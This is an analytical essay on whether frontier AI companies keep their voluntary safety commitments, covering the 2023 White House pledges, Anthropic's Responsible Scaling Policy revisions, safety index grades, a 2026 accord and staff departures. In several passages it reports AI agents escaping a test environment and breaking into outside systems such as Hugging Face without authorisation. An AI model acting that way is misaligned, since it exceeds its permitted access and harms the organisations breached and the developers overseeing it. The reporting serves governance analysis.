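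Nuclear power had INPO, a strict regulator, a mutual insurer and a financial reason to keep reactors running, all at once, so no one can test how much each contributed. A proposal that copied only the peer inspections might achieve much less than the nuclear industry did. Copying the whole combination would be safer, although some parts may have been unnecessary.

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than nuclear power or stockbroking, which can be an advantage. Maxwell and Briscoe count fewer than six major CFC producers, and this concentration made an agreement easier. But having few companies also makes punishment harder, whether under regulation or a voluntary accord, because suspending one of five AI developers would disrupt millions of customers. A regulator would need penalties between a small fine and a shutdown, such as stricter testing or a temporary limit on one model.

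AI also changes faster than reactors or chemicals. INPO could return to a reactor after two years and find it largely unchanged, and a toxicity test could take two years because the chemical would stay the same. A frontier model may be obsolete before such a test is finished. Inspectors would therefore have to follow the developer's work continuously, and rules would have to be revised quickly, as FINRA's are.

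In each of these industries, major reforms followed visible harm. Three Mile Island led to INPO, the ozone hole revived stalled negotiations, and Congress changed aircraft certification after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Kroll and colleagues quote an aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". The harm at Three Mile Island was limited because the reactor's containment held, and CFC producers had time to respond because ozone loss was gradual. A severe AI accident might come without a smaller one first to serve as a warning. If a smaller one did come first, developers would still have to treat it as a reason to stop, which Boeing and the FAA failed to do in the 132 days between the crashes.

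## What AI developers promised and what they did

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the White House eight voluntary commitments on AI safety. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- have testers attack their models before release, which the industry calls red-teaming
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
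- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label AI-made sound and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

The developers said they would keep these promises until regulations covered the same subjects. The White House set up no way to monitor whether they kept them.

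Wang, Huang and colleagues (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company gives access to its model weights only to staff who need it. They looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents gave enough evidence that it had kept that part of the commitment. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers. The whole team discussed the rest.

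Companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17% according to the paper's abstract and 23% according to its results. The figures differ because Palantir has full marks in the results table but zero in the abstract. Either way, most companies had published nothing that earned a point in this area.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A company might also withhold details of its security to avoid helping thieves. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three points for weight security, so companies could evidently disclose something about it.

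Companies averaged 92% for labelling AI-made content, largely because those that make no audio or images got full marks automatically. Without that commitment, the overall average would be about 47%. Every company earned the point for describing its models' capabilities, which it has to do anyway to sell them, but only Google and Inflection earned the point for giving their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. We would expect this pattern if companies complied out of self-interest, but a couple of questions out of 30 can't establish that they did.

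The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. Researchers faced the same selection problem with Responsible Care, but they had a federal database of earlier conduct to help solve it. Without one for AI, we can't tell from the scores whether signing changed what any company did.

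Some of the promises were also too vague to break. For example, the companies committed to "protecting children" without defining what that meant. Meta earned the point for this promise by working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes some child abuse impossible to detect. Meta also claimed that it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues disagreed because they counted only information beyond what was publicly available.

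At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included several that had not signed in 2023, such as Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea, xAI in the United States and Zhipu in China. The signatories' central promise was to develop safety frameworks for severe risks. This is easier to check than a promise to protect children, because an outsider can look for the document. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had each published a framework by June 2026, but Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not. Several companies later rewrote the frameworks they had published.

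### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest test so far of a developer's unilateral promise. Anthropic published it in September 2023, before any other company had a safety framework. The policy required Anthropic to adopt stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and release.

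Anthropic's promise always allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 exception was much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, it would also press the US government to act.

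The clause was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was binding. Karnofsky (2026) concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get this impression, but points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. He led the work on version 3.0, which Anthropic released on February 24, 2026.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risk acceptable | No such commitment |
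| Security against theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | New duties once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | New duties once AI could double the pace of progress |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |
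| Rivals with better safeguards | No commitment to match them | Anthropic will try to match them if the cost is similar |

The rewrite also means that Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards when it can't tell how careful its rivals are. Under the old policy, it started from strict safeguards and could relax them if a rival fell short. It will now adopt the strict ones only if other developers do the same or if it has a clear lead. If developers could see one another's safeguards, the two policies would often lead to the same conduct, so better verification would strengthen Anthropic's promise without any change to its wording.

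One of Anthropic's two main reasons for the change was that if it paused alone, less careful developers would overtake it and set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It would then be in the position of the developer in the prisoner's dilemma that complies alone and earns 0. Anthropic was predicting this problem, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that it has not yet arisen. The company gave up the most demanding part of its promise before the promise had required it to pause.

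The other reason was that the old policy penalized Anthropic for being honest about its models. A company has a motive not to declare that a model has reached a threshold if doing so means a long delay. In the earlier example of a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a three-month pause would cost about $1.25 billion. German banks that used their own models to report risk had a similar motive to understate it, and their estimates were too low.

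On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had reached the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold.

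A critic could say that Anthropic dropped the rule just as it was about to apply. In the company's favour, it published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk, which covered some of the same ground, and it was open about its doubts. But the episode supports Anthropic's own argument that a developer shouldn't be the only judge of whether it has reached a threshold that is burdensome to reach. Version 3.0 addressed this mostly by making the threshold less burdensome, and only partly by adding outside judges.

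### What the policy achieved

Anthropic's account of the first two and a half years suggests that the policy worked best when the required safeguards were affordable. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It put these filters and related security measures into effect in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and California, New York and the EU later required developers to publish such frameworks.

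But in the same month, Anthropic narrowed the new security standard by amending a footnote. The standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model. Previously, it had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the amendment minor, and it may have been sensible, but the company made it just as the standard was coming into use.

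The higher levels of the policy ran into technical problems as well as commercial ones. Anthropic had expected it to be fairly clear when a model crossed a threshold, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

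Some of the safeguards did not exist either. The research organisation RAND has defined a level of security that would stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that this level is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The old policy therefore failed the test of existing technology as well as the test of self-interest. Promising to pause until a company has a safeguard that nobody can build means promising to pause indefinitely, which few outsiders would have expected a company to do.

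Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research group GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, so they thought the promise was worth less than it seemed. They also thought the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept its word and fallen behind, or kept the promise on paper and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little to the danger. They prefer a company that is honest about its limits, and they value the new risk reports because these also cover some models Anthropic uses only internally.

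They still see several problems. A pause would have attracted attention and might have led governments to act, whereas admitting to unacceptable risk in a report probably won't. Anthropic could have made more promises that it can keep on its own, such as to keep a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals. It also sets those goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports. They add that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should campaign harder for regulation. Its chief executive did propose binding rules later in the year.

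Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but it makes such promises harder to rely on. If a company may drop a commitment once keeping it looks unrealistic, outsiders mainly learn from the commitment what the company expects to want. That can still be useful, and the commitment can still organise work inside the company, as the weapons filters suggest. But a government could not safely rely on the pause promise instead of a law requiring a pause.

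By July 2026, Anthropic had reached version 3.4, its fifth version in less than five months. Some of the changes added oversight. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, to request outside reviews of risk reports and gave it a say in who carries them out. Version 3.1 stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, though this does not commit it to pausing.

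The new safety goals are also not commitments, though Anthropic says it will publicly grade its progress towards them. In April, it reported that it had met two of the goals, which were to launch ambitious research projects on security and to complete an internal report on how keeping different data might improve its safeguards. Both are real steps, but neither would have required Anthropic to hold back a model.

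### Four companies that weakened their pledges

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety twice a year. For the July 2026 edition of its index, it gathered evidence up to June 3 on nine companies across 37 indicators, mostly from public documents, news reports and other organisations' tests. It also sent the companies a questionnaire, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

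The six areas were:

- risk assessment: tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders
- current harms: safety test scores, serious incidents, privacy and military use
- safety frameworks: how a company identifies risks, sets limits and decides who is responsible
- existential safety: plans and research for controlling far more capable AI
- governance: the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers
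- information sharing: openness about models and incidents, and the company's stance on regulation

| | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
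| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger limits. OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do. One reviewer said Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Another blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks "across the board".

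A conditional promise can sustain cooperation, as the threat to stop complying does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But suppose each of four developers will relax its safeguards once it believes another has done so. A single false rumour about one of them could then lead all four to relax their safeguards, and each could say it had kept to its own policy.

The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the graders share its concerns. Some of the indicators reflect its position. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another records whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. A company could be careful with its models and still score badly on both.

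Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. This argument is somewhat convincing for everyday harms, since a bank using a chatbot may well add suitable controls, but less so for deliberate misuse, since a user who wants to do harm can leave them out.

The grades are also less precise than they look. Each grader decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute does not publish their individual grades. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because it scored 2.28 and a C+ requires 2.3. Since the previous edition, the institute had also added a grader and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, so a company's grade could change even if its conduct did not.

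The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts. Williams and Freund, who are more sympathetic to Anthropic, describe the same change in its policy but disagree with the institute's graders about whether it was justified.

### The White House accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House accord. Its wording, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length, sets out four layers of control for companies that train and release frontier models:

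1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company fixes what they find.

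The clause on hacking followed several embarrassing incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. Each signatory therefore had some interest in showing customers that it had the problem under control.

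The accord covers fewer subjects than the 2023 commitments but is better structured, because it specifies who should check the controls and who should hear about failures. It is weaker on public disclosure, because none of its four layers requires a company to publish anything, while the 2023 signatories promised to publish information about their models' abilities and limits. The auditor reports to the company's own board. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

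The accord includes no penalties, and Trump described it as "morally binding". Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), dismissed it and called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

At first, the accord also had no deadlines. Officials met the companies again on December 3 and agreed on some, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

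- By December 31, 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it should also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

These dates will make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments were, since a company either has an auditor on January 1 or does not. But the first milestones concern whether teams and committees exist. Responsible Care's members also had to set up management systems and later hire auditors, and their pollution did not measurably fall as a result. The minimum standards in January will matter more because they could specify what the controls must catch, but the companies will apparently write those standards themselves.

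### Punishing a broken promise as deception

The FTC might still punish companies that break promises made under the accord, as the Cato Institute suggests, because consumer-protection law forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. If a company falsely tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models, the FTC may be able to treat the statement as deception without a new AI law.

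This would work best for precise claims. An investigator can establish whether a company has hired an auditor, but whether its controls are "robust" is a matter of opinion. The Cato Institute itself asks who would decide whether a company's controls are robust, whether a good audit would protect the company from legal action, and what would happen to a new developer that never signed the accord. A court might treat the accord as the standard of care for the whole industry, but that could take years.

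Deception law also probably would not cover the most important retreat so far, Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment, which the company announced and explained. A company that openly changes a promise before breaking it has not obviously deceived anyone, although a customer who relied on the old promise might disagree. Like the fines under SB 53, stricter enforcement of deception law would encourage companies to keep their promises but also to make vaguer ones.

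The day after the accord was signed, a senior official confirmed that the FTC was investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) links the investigation to a series of break-ins by AI systems, including one in July in which many AI agents accessed the platform Hugging Face without authorisation. The accord was only one day old, so the investigation can't have been a response to breaches of it. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents.

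The FTC could use those powers to uncover much more than a company's published framework does, but whether it will depends on its leadership. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has promised to enforce existing law strictly and has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the federal AI task force, members of which are negotiating the accord's deadlines with the companies. This may help the FTC learn what the companies have promised, but it could also make officials reluctant to announce that an agreement they helped arrange has failed.

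The Cato Institute worries instead that the accord sets no limits on government punishment, because it doesn't say what the government may do to a company that falls short. Officials could use other tools, such as export controls, against a company they disliked for unrelated reasons. A developer that fears arbitrary punishment has less reason to comply, because complying might not protect it.

### Conduct under disclosure laws

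Developers have an even shorter record under binding law than under their promises. California's SB 53 has applied for less than a year, the EU has been able to impose fines only since August, and New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force.

The laws seem to have influenced what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that as deadlines in the United States and the EU approached, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks. xAI did so despite its failing overall grade, which suggests that legal duties can influence a company that shows little interest in leading on safety. The timing doesn't prove that the laws caused these changes, since the companies might have made them anyway.

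The published frameworks still had gaps. The institute's graders found that few set numerical limits for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's framework did not make clear who could stop a release, and xAI's had no defined decision-maker or oversight body. SB 53 does not forbid these gaps, since it leaves most of a framework's contents to the developer.

The EU has a more detailed code of practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. When it opened for signature in 2025, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Refusing to sign doesn't breach the Act, which applies to companies either way. Signing doesn't guarantee much openness. In June 2026, Mistral still had no published safety framework, while Meta had one.

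Anthropic now keeps its legal duties separate from its voluntary ones. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers laws such as SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. This is a natural response to a law that punishes companies for breaking their own written rules. A careful lawyer would put only what the company is sure it can do in the legal document and leave the more ambitious aims in the voluntary one. As a result, the promises the state can most easily enforce are the more modest ones.

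No court has yet tested the claims in the California Attorney General's lawsuit over OpenAI's alleged loss-of-control incidents. If the case goes ahead, it could produce internal records and sworn testimony that none of the voluntary agreements requires.

### What the companies' documents leave out

Most of this evidence is what companies wrote about themselves. Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own publications. The Future of Life Institute also used journalism and outside tests, but says it had to assume official reports were truthful. It did not try to grade how well companies protect their model weights, the weakest item in the 2023 commitments, because companies rarely disclose this.

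A company's treatment of whistleblowers can also differ from its written policy. Meta's whistleblowing policy earned reasonable marks, but the institute's graders marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it, and for other attempts to suppress dissent. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies. Some of these cases rest on allegations that the companies may dispute. Even so, an employee deciding whether to report a danger will probably give more weight to how the last person who reported one was treated than to the policy.

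OpenAI had outside experts test its flagship model before releasing it to the public, but it disclosed that they finished only after staff had been using the model widely inside the company for some time. If the model had been able to steal data or sabotage research, it would already have had the chance. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside tests related to internal use, so its rivals may have done the same or worse.

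Documents rarely record who lost an argument. OpenAI's framework allows the company's leaders to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can't tell from the framework how often this has happened or whether the group has softened its advice to avoid being overruled.

Sometimes a company does report its own lapses. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and found it had finished one set of tests three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which could make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models significantly less safe, and extended the testing interval from three months to six so staff would not have to rush. Nobody outside the company had caught these lapses, so a developer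 that had the same ones and didn't report them would have looked more careful than Anthropic.

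## Whether companies have the will to act

A company may fail to take a safety measure that it can afford, knows how to carry out and stands to gain from, as Boeing did with pilot training. The condition C ≤ pF + L treats a company as a single decision-maker, but individual managers make the decisions, and their gains and losses differ from the company's.

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the company $5 billion. The company should install it, because it prevents $50 million in losses on average. But installing it would make the manager in charge miss a launch date and lose a $200,000 bonus. An accident would cost the manager perhaps $2 million in pay and shares, so removing a 1% chance of one is worth only $20,000 to them, and they do better by launching on time without the safeguard.

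Divided authority adds to the problem. The engineers who find a danger often can't order a delay, and the executives who can order one hear about the danger second-hand. If warnings go through four managers in turn, and each passes on 80% of those they receive, only 41% reach the executives.

### How warnings came to seem normal at NASA

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

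In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision using NASA's records and interviews with the people involved. She expected to find that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to stay on schedule, but found that they had mostly followed the rules. Hot gas had been damaging seals since the second shuttle flight in 1981, although the design was supposed to prevent any damage. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and recorded the risk as acceptable. They then compared the next case with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

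A run of successful flights made the risk look smaller than it was. *Challenger*'s last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme. If every flight had carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, the programme would still have had a 38% chance of completing the first 24 safely.

The engineers' evidence was also ambiguous, because gas had leaked past seals that were at 75°F on an earlier flight. Some engineers later said that NASA had in effect asked them to prove the launch was unsafe, when reviews normally required proof that it was safe.

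The presidential commission that investigated the accident put more weight on pressure, concluding that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. The two explanations are compatible, since commercial pressure probably affects which ambiguous evidence people find convincing. But they suggest different remedies. A heavier penalty might deter a manager who knowingly takes a risk, but would be much less likely to deter one who sincerely believes the risk is acceptable.

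KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a series of break-ins by AI models in 2026, which gave developers their own warnings. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, so it was looking for problems. Google did not disclose three break-ins from May until September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

### Organisations that have few accidents

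From the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with surprisingly few accidents, including air traffic control centres and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) reports that these organisations followed a strict hierarchy in quiet periods. When work became intense, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank.

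Weick and Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) adds other habits, such as treating near misses as evidence of a fault and distrusting simple explanations. They retell the story of a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they formally commended the seaman, which showed the rest of the crew that they could safely report mistakes.

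The researchers chose these organisations because they had good records, so the studies can't show how many other organisations with the same habits had accidents. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) looked at the American nuclear weapons command, which had also avoided catastrophe, and found a series of near accidents that officials had played down or failed to learn from. An aircraft carrier also has advantages over an AI developer, because its crew repeats the same operation thousands of times and it doesn't lose customers to competitors while the crew searches the deck.

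In 2023, before any frontier developer had published a safety framework, some people working on AI safety used this research to argue that AI companies would find a popular plan hard to carry out, even if it was technically sound. The plan was to develop AI cautiously, using each generation of models to help make the next one safe and pausing when necessary. A company's leaders and best researchers would have to believe in the danger, decide in advance when and how to stop, and keep safety among their top few priorities. One critic thought even this was too optimistic, arguing that a company can have only one top priority and that a company that chose safety might never become established.

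Another participant in that debate had a spouse who worked in a high-containment virus laboratory. The scientists there had trained for about a month and passed an exam, but still put off replacing filters in their protective suits because nothing had gone wrong. The story is second-hand, but it resembles Vaughan's finding at NASA that people who understand a danger well can still get used to it.

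### What AI company staff have said

Several people who left OpenAI have described similar pressures. Jan Leike, who co-led the team that was promised 20% of the company's computing power, left in May 2024. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Leike said the team sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Brundage left that October and gave a more economic explanation. Quoted in Fortune (2024), Brundage said that companies' interests differ from society's, and that companies are encouraged to cut corners because it is hard to prove how safe they are.

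Deadlines also seem to have shortened testing. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had once allowed months for safety tests but now allowed days. Better automated tests could explain some of the reduction, but a study that needs weeks, such as a laboratory trial, can't be done in a few days.

More people left in 2026. In one week in February, at least four senior figures quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with public statements, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Their reasons varied. David Robinson, who had helped lead safety work at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the White House accord was "no substitute for hard law". KSL reports that he was worried that generations of models were now only weeks apart. In September, an engineer left Anthropic and called for a pause.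 Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026) summarises a claim, apparently by the same engineer, that people building AI privately believe it could kill everyone by 2030.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Many more people signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement published on July 28, 2026. A copy of the list from that day has 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and the number soon reached 1,224 and later 1,386. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

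In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi quotes their explanation that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios took this to mean that no company could risk doing so. The letter's wording is a little weaker, since a company can resist pressure if it is willing to accept the consequences.

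Signing required little courage at some of these companies. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and the signatories committed to nothing. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24%) stayed anonymous. They may have feared their employers or not wanted publicity.

People who sign or resign are not a random sample of staff. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all frontier developers' employees, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The rest may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never considered the question. Departures are even more selective. If 10% of a company's staff are alarmed about safety and they are five times as likely to leave as their colleagues, they will make up 36% of departures. But some of the most worried people stay because they think they can do more good inside.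 Testimony from people who sign or resign is therefore weak evidence of what most employees think. It is better evidence about particular events, such as whether a safety team got the computers it was promised, because other people and records can confirm or contradict it.

### OpenAI's pauses

Decisions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of will than statements. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. OpenAI also shut down and encrypted an unreleased model involved in the breach, and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI had never planned to sell that model, so shutting it down meant losing research time but no revenue.

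A pause right after a break-in is weaker evidence of a company's will to act than a pause before one would be. OpenAI needed to find out what its agents had done, and another breach during the investigation would have been very damaging. Nolan adds that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework, at which the company had pledged to stop development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm that the incident had reached that level, so it is hard to attribute the pause to the framework.

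OpenAI's decision of September 28 is more impressive. According to KTVU, the company halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. This probably cost OpenAI more than setting aside a prototype, because a product that is ready to sell brings in money straight away. The decision also shows that researchers could stop a launch, at least after a summer of bad publicity.

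### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic used the delay for security and alignment work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Some of this work would have been in the company's interest anyway, since better security protects its trade secrets as well as the public.

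According to WPXI, Amodei argues that six weeks is "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would use up about half that lead.

But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, whose model produced the estimate, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

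Both claims can be true because they are about different things. Amodei is comparing when Anthropic and its rivals will have their next models. Lifland is estimating when AI will become dangerous, which depends mostly on research, and Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their training methods while they wait, so a run that starts in January will begin with better methods than one that started in November. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If, for illustration, that help would have made research 6% faster, the six-week delay to the model would delay the field by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days.

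Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects this promise to matter more, even though it sounds like a smaller sacrifice, because the wait applies to every new model and directly slows the research. If Anthropic kept to it for as long as AI was speeding up research, Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

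The six-week delay may not have cost Anthropic any money. Its shares, which it had listed on November 19, closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the announcement may not have caused the rise. The same blog notes that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, in a filing that listed risks to its business. A company can face legal penalties for false statements in such a filing, so Anthropic probably did delay something. But outsiders never saw the original schedule, and Anthropic released its new products on time.

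Amodei has a better example of a company making a sacrifice. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and in October Amodei estimated that this had probably used up much of a several-month lead. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remains unconvinced, noting that Amodei was very concerned about AI's dangers but not enough to delay Anthropic's listing. thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. That seems fair, and it means outsiders can't predict what Anthropic will do when it has more to lose.

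### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Wang, at about the time it halted the GPT-6.1 Astra rollout. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found more than the three had disclosed. They insisted that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was very forgiving of honest mistakes.

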